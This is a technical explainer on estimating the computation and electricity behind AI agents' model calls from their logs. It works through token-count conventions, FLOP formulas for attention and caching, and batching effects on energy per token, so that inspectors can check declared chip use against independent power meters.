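# Estimating computation and energy from the logs of AI agents

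## What the logs record and what the meters read

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by calling a language model repeatedly. The model's response may specify a command to run or a file or web page to fetch. The program does this, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Agent software commonly logs these calls and counts the text that goes into and comes out of each one. From such a log, one can estimate how many arithmetic operations the chips performed and how much electricity they used. People who work on verification study how a government or an auditor could check what a company does with its AI chips. The estimate is useful to them because they can compare it with readings from a meter that the company does not control.

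In the simplest case, a company declares a week of agent activity on a group of chips and gives the log to an inspector, who checks it against a power reading for the same chips and week. The log and the reading share no unit, so comparing them takes several conversions, each with its own uncertainty. Data that pairs logs with power measurements is also scarce. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026), a study of electricity demand in AI data centers, used a public trace of model requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The trace has no power measurements, so the study took energy values from a separate benchmark.

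### Inside a model call

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of one. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and processing a token consists mostly of multiplying and adding with those weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. The weights used for a token are called the active parameters. They account for most of the arithmetic and can be a small fraction of the model's total.

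A call has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the new input tokens in parallel. During decode, it then writes the output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

For every token it processes, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values. The server keeps these in memory as the KV cache and reads them again for each new token. A server with prefix caching can also reuse them across calls when the beginning of the input matches an earlier call. Agents benefit from this more than most users do, because each of their calls normally resends the whole conversation so far. An input token whose stored results are reused is called a cached token, and it skips prefill. A fresh token must go through prefill, even if the server then caches its results for later calls.

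Servers also batch requests. A chip decodes several at once and reads the weights from memory once per step for all of them. The batch occupancy is the number of requests the chip is decoding together. These requests share the energy of each step, so the energy used by one agent's call depends partly on other users' requests at the time.

### One task through the logs

Suppose an agent is asked to find out why a software test fails. Its first call to the model might contain 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the request. The model writes 300 tokens, ending with a command to run the test. The agent runs it, appends 2,000 tokens of output and calls the model again. The second call contains 22,300 tokens, but if the cache still holds the first 20,000, only 2,300 are fresh. The model may then pass part of the task to a sub-agent, which makes its own calls.

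The top layer is the orchestration log, which the agent software keeps. Anthropic documents this log field by field for its programming agent, Claude Code. Each model request produces an event with the model's name, a timestamp, a duration and separate counts of input, output, cache-read and cache-write tokens. Each completed tool call produces another event, with the tool's name, its running time and the sizes of its input and result. Recent versions label a sub-agent's events with the identifiers of the sub-agent and the agent that launched it. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, a guide for developers who build on the same software, describes the records of one task as a tree, with the sub-agent's model requests nested under the tool call that started the sub-agent.

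The logs are incomplete. Failed or aborted requests may lack token counts, even though a chip may already have done some of the work. If an operator kills the process, records not yet exported are lost, and sub-agent records can be incomplete for other reasons too. The logs contain even less about commands. By default they omit a command's text, and Claude Code does not pass its telemetry settings to programs that the command starts. If an agent launches a training job with a command, the log may show that the tool call lasted three hours but nothing about the operations the job performed.

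Even complete token counts need care, because conventions differ. In Claude Code's log, "input" excludes tokens read from or written to the cache. In OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, an open standard for such fields, the input total includes both. The standard likewise counts reasoning tokens, which the model writes while working towards an answer, within the output total, so adding them again would count them twice. One call looks like this under the two conventions:

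| Token count for the same call | OpenTelemetry | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input | 100 | 25 |
| Read from cache | 50 | 50 |
| Written to cache | 25 | 25 |
| Fresh tokens | 100 − 50 = 50 | 25 + 25 = 50 |

Someone who applied Claude Code's rule to the OpenTelemetry numbers would get 125 fresh tokens instead of 50.

Claude Code's request event doesn't record which chip served the call or how full the batch was. An auditor has to get those from the serving software. *Production Metrics*, the reference for the metrics of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, lists the number of requests in the running batch, the share of the KV cache in use and the number of tokens supplied by the prefix cache. vLLM also counts preemptions, in which it interrupts a request to free up resources and may have to repeat some of the work. Newer counters divide prompt tokens by source. Most of these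 figures describe the whole server, so an auditor has to match them to individual calls by time.

NVIDIA's monitoring software can also read measurements from the chip. The company's *Field Identifiers* lists the available quantities, including present power in watts and total energy in millijoules since the driver was last reloaded. Subtracting an earlier energy total from a later one gives the energy used in between. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes a hardware counter for the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that do most matrix arithmetic, are active. The operator controls the hardware and software that produce all these readings, so an inspector who distrusts the operator needs a meter outside the chip.

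### Operations, energy and the position of the meter

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. The term can refer to either of two totals. Model FLOPs are the operations that the model's mathematics requires for a given input and output, and they can be estimated from a log of tokens. Hardware operations are those the chip executes, including repeated, padded or discarded work. During training, for example, software often recomputes intermediate results because storing and fetching them would take longer. This repeated arithmetic uses electricity but doesn't add to the model FLOPs. For that reason, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a study of what an inspector can learn from power measurements, counts hardware operations throughout.

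Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, while energy is power added up over time, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. A chip that draws 500 watts for an hour uses half a kilowatt-hour, or 1.8 million joules. To check a claim about a week of work, the inspector needs power readings throughout the week or a meter that accumulates energy, because a single power reading shows only the rate at that moment.

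A meter's position determines what its reading includes. The closest position is the chip's own power supply. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the auxiliary supply of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled it about 200,000 times a second. The probe measured current, so calculating power also requires the voltage. A meter on a server's power feed covers processors, memory and fans as well as the AI chips. A meter at the facility's connection also covers cooling and electrical losses. PUE expresses this facility overhead as the ratio of the facility's total energy to the energy its computing equipment uses.

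*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) represents facility power as a static overhead plus the power of the AI workload. It treats the power supplies, distribution equipment and any batteries or other storage between the chips and the meter as passing power through unchanged. This simplification is convenient for studying power patterns, but converting chip energy to facility energy requires including the losses in that equipment.

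*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off for inspectors. A few standard electricity meters may cover a whole data center, but the inspector must then estimate and subtract the electricity used by everything except the AI chips, which adds error. Precise readings for individual chips avoid the subtraction but require installing devices between thousands of chips and their power supplies.

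### Compute accounting

The idea of checking declared work against total work predates agent logs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a data center that keeps a registry of its chips' activities and lets a verifier check it. The data center then shows that too few chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip active for one hour) remain for a forbidden training run.

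The term "compute accounting" has also been used more narrowly to mean an estimate of how much computation a customer used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes such an estimate for cloud companies, calculated by multiplying peak operations per second, utilization, active seconds and the number of chips. This gives a total from the provider's allocation logs and usage records, but no second total to compare it with. Baker and colleagues include a comparison in their definition, in which the inspector estimates the total computation that took place and checks that declared uses account for a high fraction of it.

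No simple measurement gives a chip's rate of computation. Baker and colleagues cite utilization figures from below 1% to around 90% of the theoretical peak, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. They propose three workarounds, each of which relies on a separate check that the declared work took place, such as running parts of it again.

**Option A** assumes that the operator ran the declared work efficiently. The inspector counts active chip-hours, perhaps with a meter on each server's supply, and calculates how many of them the declared work needed:

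chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU)

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak throughput that goes into the model's operations. Suppose a log implies 10²¹ model operations on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At an assumed MFU of 50%, the declared work accounts for about 556 chip-hours. An honest operator whose software reached only 25% would have used about 1,111, and half of those hours would look undeclared. But the inspector has reason to set MFU high, because a low figure would let an efficient operator finish the declared work early and use the remaining hours for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest using an MFU that is achievable in practice and giving operators technical help to reach it. Agent workloads make that figure harder to choose, because decode tends to leave much of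 a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

**Option B** compares operations. The inspector multiplies measured power by the chip's energy efficiency, in operations per joule, and sums the result over time to estimate hardware operations. The inspector then compares this estimate with the declared model operations multiplied by an allowed ratio of hardware operations to model FLOPs. This assumes that the declared work involved little repetition, and the strictest version sets the ratio to 1. Inference, the use of a trained model, meets that condition by default according to Baker and colleagues, so the option suits agents' model calls better than training jobs they launch. But efficiency varies with number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature, so the same power reading may fit different amounts of work.

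**Option C** assumes that declared work has a recognizable physical signature, such as a pattern of power over time. The inspector counts active chip-hours and accepts those whose signature matches the declaration. Kimpson's experiment is a close test of this assumption. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of electrical current during permitted work (prefill, decode and idling), then hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

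The result depended heavily on good reference recordings. When the detector had learned only decode and the alarm threshold was set on both decode and idling, the system missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. The test also used a single chip and small models of 168 million parameters. A signature identifies the kind of work but not the amount, and Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might compress a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature.

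A hidden job would also need memory, which operation counts leave out. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes "resource accounting" to cover it. The operator would keep a manifest of what the hardware was doing at each time, and the inspector would re-run random samples. A simulation would then calculate how much of the chips' memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic capacity the declared work would have used, and the inspector would compare this with the number of tokens the machines generated. If the chips were nearly full but produced half the expected tokens, another job may have used some of their capacity. Cankaya does not yet offer an experimental test of the method.

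The same draft recommends logging the batch size of every pass through the model, so that the inspector can reproduce the original calculation exactly, down to rounding errors. Cankaya notes that batch size is the only setting required for this that changes during inference. It is a single integer, and logging it would also fill the largest gap in an agent's token record.

### The rule for comparing log and meter

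An inspector can compare the log with the meter by converting the logged computation into energy. The inspector takes the number of model FLOPs from the log and adjusts it for repeated work to get the number of hardware operations. Multiplying that number by low and high values for energy per operation, then adding low and high values for overhead, gives a range of predicted energy use. The meter reading should fall within that range.

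lowest predicted energy ≤ metered energy ≤ highest predicted energy

The estimate from the logs and the meter reading must cover the same machines, period and measurement boundary. Suppose the logged calls should have used between 400 and 700 kilowatt-hours at the servers, and idle power, fans and other overhead between 100 and 150. The expected total is then between 500 and 850 kilowatt-hours. A meter reading of 620 would be consistent with the logs, but a reading of 900 would leave at least 50 kilowatt-hours unexplained, which might come from undeclared work or from calls that the logging software lost.

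Kimpson and colleagues test only the upper edge of the band, because they assume that the declared work ran and extra work can only add energy. An inspector who does not make that assumption must also test the lower edge. An operator could pad the log with calls that never happened, raising the predicted energy to make room for hidden work. If the meter then showed 450 kilowatt-hours, the reading would be at least 50 kilowatt-hours below the prediction. But if hidden work filled the gap, the reading could fall inside the band and pass, so the value of the test depends on how narrow the band can justifiably be.

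## Counting operations from token counts and model architecture

Predicting energy from a log starts with calculating the model FLOPs. The log contains the token counts, and the model's dimensions determine the number of operations per token. Nearly all of these operations are in matrix multiplications, and the number in each multiplication depends on the sizes of the matrices. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, cites 99.8% as matrix multiplication's share of the arithmetic in one type of transformer layer.

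### Two operations per active parameter

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. Each layer multiplies this list by several matrices of weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition to a running sum, or 2 FLOPs, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to relate a model's performance to its size and the computation used to train it. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8.03 billion parameters, the rule gives 16.1 billion FLOPs per token.

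Some publications use 6N operations per token, which is the count for training. Training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, as *CWM* (2025) derives for its own model. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) applies the factor of six to inference, which triples the count. *Reviser* (2026) counts a multiply-add as one operation instead of two, so its figures are half the equivalent FLOP counts and need doubling before comparison.

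The 2N rule is also slightly too high for Llama-3.1-8B. About 0.53 billion of the model's parameters form a table for looking up input tokens, which takes no multiplication. Another 0.53 billion form the vocabulary layer, which scores every possible next token. During prefill, only the last position needs those scores. Excluding the lookup table from both phases and the vocabulary layer from prefill gives 14.0 billion FLOPs per token in prefill and 15.0 billion in decode, so the rule overstates prefill by 15% and decode by 7%.

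### Attention and the length of the context

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. For each token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token so far to get a score for each, then adds up the values in proportion to the scores. These two steps are matrix products that involve no weights. Each query-key pair takes one multiply-add per unit of width in each product, or 4 FLOPs per unit of width in total. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, that comes to 524,288 FLOPs per pair across all layers.

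A token at position 68,000 thus needs 35.7 billion FLOPs for attention, about two and a half times as many as for the weights. The two are equal at around 26,600 tokens of context. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, they are equal when the context is 12 times the model's width, so attention is negligible only far below that length. Kaplan and colleagues treated attention as minor in any context shorter than that, and they could ignore it because most of their models had a context of only 1,024 tokens. Agents often work with contexts longer than 12 times the width. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) cites a median prompt of 68,000 tokens for agents, up from about 1,000 for earlier uses.

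They also give formulas that include grouped-query attention. A layer splits its queries, keys and values into parallel heads. In the original design each query head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several query heads share one set. Let R be the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads, which is 8/32 = 1/4 for Llama-3.1-8B. With L layers, width d, T_in input tokens and T_out output tokens, the formulas are:

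prefill FLOPs = L × [4 d² (5 + R) T_in + 4 d T_in²]

decode FLOPs = L × [4 d² (5 + R) T_out + 4 d (T_in T_out + T_out (T_out − 1)/2)]

The first term in each line covers the weights. Computing the queries takes 2d² FLOPs per token, combining the heads' outputs takes another 2d², and computing the keys and the values takes 2d²R each. The feed-forward network adds 16d². The second term covers attention. In decode, each new token attends to the input and all earlier output, and summing over these growing contexts gives the expression in parentheses.

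Grouping reduces R, which reduces the arithmetic for keys and values and the size of the KV cache. It doesn't reduce the attention term, because every query head still processes every earlier token. The phase also has little effect on the operation count. *Reviser* notes that processing a text in one causal pass takes as much attention arithmetic as writing it token by token with a cache. The phases differ in how much data the chip has to move, which affects energy use.

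The 16d² term assumes that the feed-forward network has two matrices and is four times as wide as the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the network has three matrices and is 3.5 times as wide as the model, so the formula gives 11.3 billion FLOPs per token for the weights instead of 14.0 billion, which is 19% too low. When an equation is fitted to energy measurements, its coefficients may correct for part of such an error. A count of operations has no such correction, so it should use the model's actual matrices.

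### Choosing a convention for attention

Published formulas for attention in prefill differ by up to a factor of four, partly because they treat the causal mask differently. The mask stops a token from attending to later tokens, which rules out about half of all query-key pairs. Efficient software skips these pairs, but Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues count them. *What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts only the pairs that the mask allows. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026), which proposes billing AI use in a common unit, also applies the mask. However, it counts only one multiply-add per pair and unit of width, and the two products in attention require two.

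| Convention | Products counted | Causal mask | Attention FLOPs for T uncached tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 68,000 |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues | 2 | no | 4LdT² | 2.42 × 10¹⁵ |
| Du and colleagues | 2 | yes | about 2LdT² | 1.21 × 10¹⁵ |
| Aun and colleagues | 1 | yes | LdT² | 0.61 × 10¹⁵ |

Aun and colleagues call their way of counting the scaling-law convention, but the attention term in Kaplan's paper can be read in two ways. It could count one of attention's two matrix products over the whole context, or both products over the half that the causal mask allows. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares several formulas, uses the second reading. If that reading is right, halving the term again for the mask undercounts the attention operations by half.

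Even the papers on successive versions of FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, count operations differently. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports training speeds with the unmasked formula, for consistency with earlier work, but acknowledges that one could argue for halving the attention term. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) halves that term when a causal mask applies.

Du and colleagues' convention is best for reconciliation because it counts both attention products and leaves out token pairs that efficient software never computes. It also counts the actual feed-forward matrices, the active experts and the vocabulary layer.

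### One agent call, counted

Take a call to Llama-3.1-8B with 63,000 cached tokens, 5,000 fresh tokens and 247 output tokens. The formula of Du and colleagues covers a request without a cache, but adding a cached prefix is straightforward:

model FLOPs = A × (fresh + output − 1) + B × pairs + H × output

pairs = fresh × cached + fresh × (fresh + 1)/2 + (output − 1) × (cached + fresh) + output × (output − 1)/2

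Here A is the number of FLOPs per token for the layers' weights (13.96 billion), B is the number per pair for attention (524,288), and H is the number per output token for the vocabulary layer (1.05 billion). The formula subtracts one because prefill already produces the first output token, leaving 246 decode steps.

| Part of the call | FLOPs (10¹²) |
|---|---:|
| Weights, fresh tokens | 69.8 |
| Attention from fresh tokens to cached tokens | 165.2 |
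| Attention among fresh tokens | 6.6 |
| Weights, decode | 3.7 |
| Attention, decode | 8.8 |
| **Total** | **254** |

The call takes about 2.54 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Attention accounts for 71% of them and decode for 5%. If we estimated the FLOPs for the weights as 2N per token, with N including all 8.03 billion parameters, the total would be 2.65 × 10¹⁴.

Cached tokens skip prefill, but every fresh token still has to attend to them. This attention is the largest item, at 65% of the total, and a formula that takes only the fresh tokens as input leaves it out. Aun and colleagues omit it from their main formula and estimate it at 0.13% of the computation for their reference job, which has 1,800 input tokens, 30% of them cached. In a long agent conversation, omitting it would leave out most of the operations.

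Misreading the log can cause even larger errors. Treating the cached tokens as fresh gives 2.17 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 8.6 times the correct count. Counting only the output tokens, at 2N each, gives 4.0 × 10¹² FLOPs, about one sixty-fourth of the correct count. Correctly counting both fresh and output tokens at 2N each, but ignoring attention, gives a third of it.

The dispute over the causal mask matters less here than without a cache. Fresh tokens can attend to the entire cached prefix, so the mask excludes pairs only among the fresh tokens. Ignoring the mask raises the total by under 3%, but counting one attention product instead of two still lowers it by 36%.

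### Architectures that change the count

In a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters. Mixtral-8×7B uses two of its eight experts for each token, according to *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025). Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128 experts in each layer, and about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for each token. Setting N to 30 billion would overstate the weight arithmetic about tenfold. Du and colleagues also count the operations of the small router that chooses the experts.

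An operation count can be wrong even when the active share is known. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 chips for a mixture-of-experts model that compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. The training software's formula used the full 2,048, which inflated the reported operations about threefold. The formula put the job at 54% of the chips' peak rate, while hardware counters indicated 26%. The corrected formula gave 18%. The same team found another error in software that treated every layer of a hybrid model as ordinary attention plus a dense feed-forward network. Both errors occurred in developers' counts of their own models, so an inspector should check a declared formula against the architecture even when the operator is honest.

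Some models also use sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so the computation per token stops growing once the context is longer than the window. If half of the layers in the worked example had a window of 4,096 tokens, the total would fall from 2.54 × 10¹⁴ to 1.69 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

Sparse attention selects which earlier tokens to use, and the selection itself takes computation. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) gives formulas for two methods that keep a fixed number of keys, including the computation for a router or indexer. Its own method computes the first product in full to score all earlier tokens, then skips most of the second. In training on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, it kept on average 1,066 of roughly 16,400 keys per query, but attention in the forward pass still took a little over half the computation of full attention. An inspector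 who assumed that computation falls in proportion to the keys kept would predict about 7%.

### Operations the chip performs beyond the model's

The count so far includes only the operations the model requires. An operator's serving software can make the chip perform more, and for decode the difference can be large. The strictest version of Option B in compute accounting assumes that the two counts are equal, which is reasonable for long prefills but often wrong for decode.

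Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small program, the drafter, propose several tokens that the main model then checks in one pass. The model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. The chip processes the rejected tokens even though they never appear in the output. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Only Accepted Tokens Count* for 11 models and five kinds of drafter on NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips. They used the serving software's default mode throughout, in which the model checks the full number of tokens at every step, regardless of how many it accepts.

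With one drafter, Qwen3-4B checked 16 tokens per step and accepted fewer than three. Even counting the extra token the model itself adds, it checked at least four tokens for each token of output. The acceptance rate also depends on the text. A drafter trained for a programming model had 5.9 tokens accepted per step on code, but 2.0 to 3.0 in conversation.

Two operators can therefore have identical logs and different operation counts. Ma and colleagues compared two drafters in conversations with two of Google's Gemma models. One drafter had the model check 16 tokens per step and the other six. The model accepted 3.3 to 3.5 tokens per step with either, so the first drafter caused about 2.7 times as much checking for the same output. The drafter's own computation also uses energy. On the dense models, which use all their weights for every token, it took up to 45% of decode energy.

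The effect is modest in the worked call because decode is a small part of the total. If the model checked four tokens for each one it wrote, the total would rise by about 15%, not counting the drafter's operations. For a call with a short prompt and a long answer, the total could nearly quadruple.

Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size, called tiles. When a matrix doesn't fill its tiles, the software pads the rest with zeros, and the chip multiplies those too. In decode, each request in the batch supplies one row of the matrix, so a small batch leaves most of a tile empty. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) found that NVIDIA's standard library had no tile with fewer than 64 rows on an H100 for the multiplication that produces queries, keys and values in Llama-3-8B. Eight requests would fill an eighth of a 64-row tile.

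Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, read the hardware counters of an NVIDIA A100 running decode on Llama-3.1-8B in batches of one to 32. The chip issued up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed, and the extra operations were padding, which multiplies by zero. Padding increased energy use by much less, because multiplying by zero takes about half as much energy as useful arithmetic and because most of the energy used in decode goes to things other than matrix operations. Padding, including the data traffic it caused within the chip, accounted for up to 20.5% of dynamic energy, the part that depends on the chip's activity.

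At the highest measured ratio, padding the weight arithmetic in decode would nearly double the operation count of the worked call, from 2.54 × 10¹⁴ to about 4.9 × 10¹⁴. With 32 requests filling half of a 64-row tile, padding would add less than 2%. Batch occupancy therefore affects the operation count as well as the energy.

The overhead factors for padding and rejected draft tokens shouldn't be multiplied together, because draft tokens can take the place of padding. If a single request occupies a tile of 64 rows, checking 16 tokens at once fills rows that would otherwise hold zeros. The number of issued weight operations per step stays the same, and the request needs fewer steps.

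Padding wastes much less computation in prefill. Pedersen and colleagues measured square matrices on two generations of NVIDIA chips. For sizes of at least 4,096 that were multiples of 128, padding added 2–3% on average and 9% at most. For other sizes above 4,096, it added about 5% on average. Below 512, the overhead could exceed 50%. The 5,000 fresh tokens in the worked call would take up 40 blocks of 128 rows, leaving 120 rows unused, an overhead of 2.4%.

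An inspector who knows the batch size can predict much of this. Karfakis and colleagues calculated matrix operations and memory traffic from the model's architecture and the chip's specifications, without fitting anything to measurements of language models. Across 151 runs that included prefill, decode and training, their predictions differed from hardware counter readings by 3.3% on average on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100.

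**Lost cache entries.** A server may delete a conversation's KV cache to make room for others, for example while the agent waits for a command to finish. The next call then has to process those tokens again. If the log separates cached from fresh tokens correctly, it lists them as fresh and the formula counts them. If the server preempts a call partway through, it may repeat the prefill, but the agent's log still lists every token once, so the formula misses the repeated work. Losing the whole cache near the end of the worked call could add about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 8.5 times the original work. vLLM's preemption counter would show that a preemption happened, but matching it to a particular call requires the server's own records.

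**Number format.** Models can store and multiply numbers with 16, eight or four bits. The format doesn't change the count, since a multiplication is one FLOP at any precision, but it does change how long the work takes and how much energy it uses. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion with eight-bit ones. Real gains are somewhat smaller. On the newer GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured speeds 1.78, 3.27 and 6.10 times that of NVIDIA's TF32 format for 16-, eight- and four-bit numbers, against theoretical factors of two, four and eight. A declaration in FLOPs should therefore state the format, or the inspector can't convert it into chip-hours or joules.

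### When the architecture is secret

The leading AI companies don't publish the dimensions of their models. However, the formula needs only three numbers for a given model: the number of operations per processed token, per query-key pair and per output token. A company could disclose these, or ranges for them, without revealing how many layers the model has or how it divides them into experts. Aun and colleagues propose something similar for billing, a public registry with versioned coefficients for each model. An inspector would still need a way to check the numbers.

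Even if nothing about the model is disclosed, the log can bound the ratio of operations between some calls. Suppose an inspector wants to know how many more operations the worked call would have required if its cached tokens were really fresh. The number of processed tokens would rise 13-fold and the number of query-key pairs 6.8-fold. For any model with full attention in every layer, the operations must rise by a factor between those two, ignoring the small contribution of the vocabulary layer. For Llama-3.1-8B the factor is 8.6. The same reasoning works for any two logs from the same model, but it gives only ratios, so the inspector needs another source for an absolute figure.

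The chips' peak rate sets an upper limit on the number of operations. It equals the number of processing units, times the operations each performs per clock cycle, times the clock frequency. For the H100 with 16-bit numbers, Pedersen and colleagues calculate 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or 989 trillion operations a second. Eight such chips can perform at most 2.85 × 10¹⁹ operations in an hour. If they served 20,000 calls like the one in the worked example in that hour, they processed about 105 million fresh and output tokens, which allows at most 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The model therefore had at most about 136 billion active parameters, or twice that with eight-bit arithmetic. Running the same calls on Llama-3.1-8B would use 18% of the chips' peak capacity.

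Hardware counters can tighten the limit. Pedersen and colleagues estimate the share of peak throughput in use by multiplying the tensor-core activity reading by the ratio of the actual to the maximum clock frequency, which requires no knowledge of the model. For 79% of 608 training jobs, the estimate was within ten percentage points of the software's own figure, and the largest disagreements came from errors in the software's formulas. If the estimate for the eight chips were 30%, the limit would fall from 136 billion active parameters to about 41 billion. The true parameter count could be much lower, because the counter includes padding and rejected drafts. The counter also misses arithmetic outside the tensor cores, and Karfakis and colleagues note that some decode operations run there.

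## How batching and caching change the energy of a token

No single factor converts an operation count into joules. In the worked call to Llama-3.1-8B, decode accounts for only 5% of the operations but takes most of the chip's time. Decode speed is limited by how fast the chip can read data from its memory, and the amount it reads for each token depends on how many other requests it is serving.

### Memory traffic in decode

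To write one token, the chip has to read all the active weights. At 16 bits each, the weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up 16 GB. (About 1 GB of this is the table for looking up input tokens, which decode hardly uses, but 16 GB is close enough here.) An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so one pass through the weights takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token in a short context would take about 0.015 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, so the arithmetic units are idle for almost the whole step.

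Batching gives them more work, because n requests need only one reading of the weights per step. The requests can't share their KV caches in the same way, because each attends to its own conversation. Aun and colleagues therefore give the memory traffic per output token as

memory traffic per token = W/n + K

where W is the size of the active weights and K is the size of one request's KV cache, both in bytes. For each token of context, Llama-3.1-8B stores a key and a value for each of eight key-value heads in each of 32 layers. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of two bytes, so a token takes up 131,072 bytes. A context of 68,000 tokens takes up 8.9 GB, more than half as much as the weights.

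| Requests decoded together | GB per token, 2,000-token context | GB per token, 68,000-token context |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16.3 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| 64 | 0.5 | exceeds the memory of one H100 |

In prefill, the chip reads the weights once for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. Prefill in the worked call would take 0.24 seconds at the H100's peak arithmetic rate. If the chip served no other requests, the 246 decode steps would take 1.8 seconds at its peak memory speed, or 88% of the total time. Real software reaches neither peak, but even if prefill ran at half the peak arithmetic rate and decode ran at the peak memory speed, decode would still take 79% of the time.

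### Long contexts weaken batching

At 2,000 tokens of context, batching 64 requests instead of running one cuts the memory traffic per token about 32-fold. At 68,000 tokens, even an unlimited batch could cut it only 2.8-fold, because the GPU still has to read 8.9 GB of cache for each request. An H100 with 80 GB of memory has room for only seven such requests besides the weights, which limits the reduction to 2.2-fold.

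Measurements also show that batching saves less energy per token when prompts are long. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured Llama-3.2-1B on an H200 with 512 output tokens per request. A batch of 16 used 11.2 times less energy per token than a single request when the prompt had 512 tokens, but only 3.7 times less when it had 4,096. Long answers also fill the memory, which limits the batch size. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single B200 chip could run Qwen 3 32B with a batch of 512 in ordinary conversation but only 128 on reasoning problems.

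### From bytes to joules

Memory traffic is only a proxy for energy. The chip also draws power while it waits, so a slow step uses more energy than the data movement alone would suggest. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured what a step uses in total. They found that its energy has two parts:

energy of a step = shared energy + the sum of each request's own energy

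The energy that requests in a batch share in each decode step goes mostly to reading the weights. On H100s, this shared energy was 0.172 to 0.212 joules per gigabyte of weights for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each request also adds a constant amount of energy, which corresponds to the computation for one token, and an amount proportional to its context length, which corresponds to reading the KV cache.

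For Qwen2.5-7B with 512-token prompts, a decode step used 2.66 joules with one request in the batch and 9.15 joules with 256, so the energy per token fell by a factor of 74, to 0.036 joules. At 0.172 to 0.212 joules per gigabyte, reading the weights of Llama-3.1-8B would use about 2.8 to 3.4 joules per step. If reading the cache uses as much energy per gigabyte, decode in the worked call uses roughly 1,050 to 1,300 joules when the call runs alone on the chip and 470 to 580 joules when it runs in a batch of seven.

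The shared part can account for most of the energy or only a small fraction of it. In batches of eight requests on Qwen2.5-7B, it made up 83% and 89% of the energy in two sets of conversations, 68% in a set of agent requests, and 18% in a set of code requests with long inputs and short outputs. Luo and colleagues ran these tests without prefix caching. With caching, the percentage for agent requests would probably be higher, because they would need less prefill.

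An inspector can estimate a chip's total energy from the number of steps it took, without dividing the shared energy among requests. If each request gains one token per step, the number of steps is the number of output tokens divided by the average occupancy. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B writes a million tokens after short prompts. Not counting prefill, this takes 125,000 steps and about 350 kilojoules at an average occupancy of eight, but 15,625 steps and about 67 kilojoules at an average of 64, and the agents' logs could be the same in both cases.

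Luo and colleagues predicted the energy of random subsets of requests from recorded traffic. The average error was 0.2–0.7% when they used the steps the chip took for each subset, and 1.4–5.7% when they used the steps from the run with all the requests. Calibration also matters, because the shared energy differed by 3.0–3.7% between two chips of the same type, and splitting a model across two or four H100s raised it by 14–40%.

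### The metering theorem

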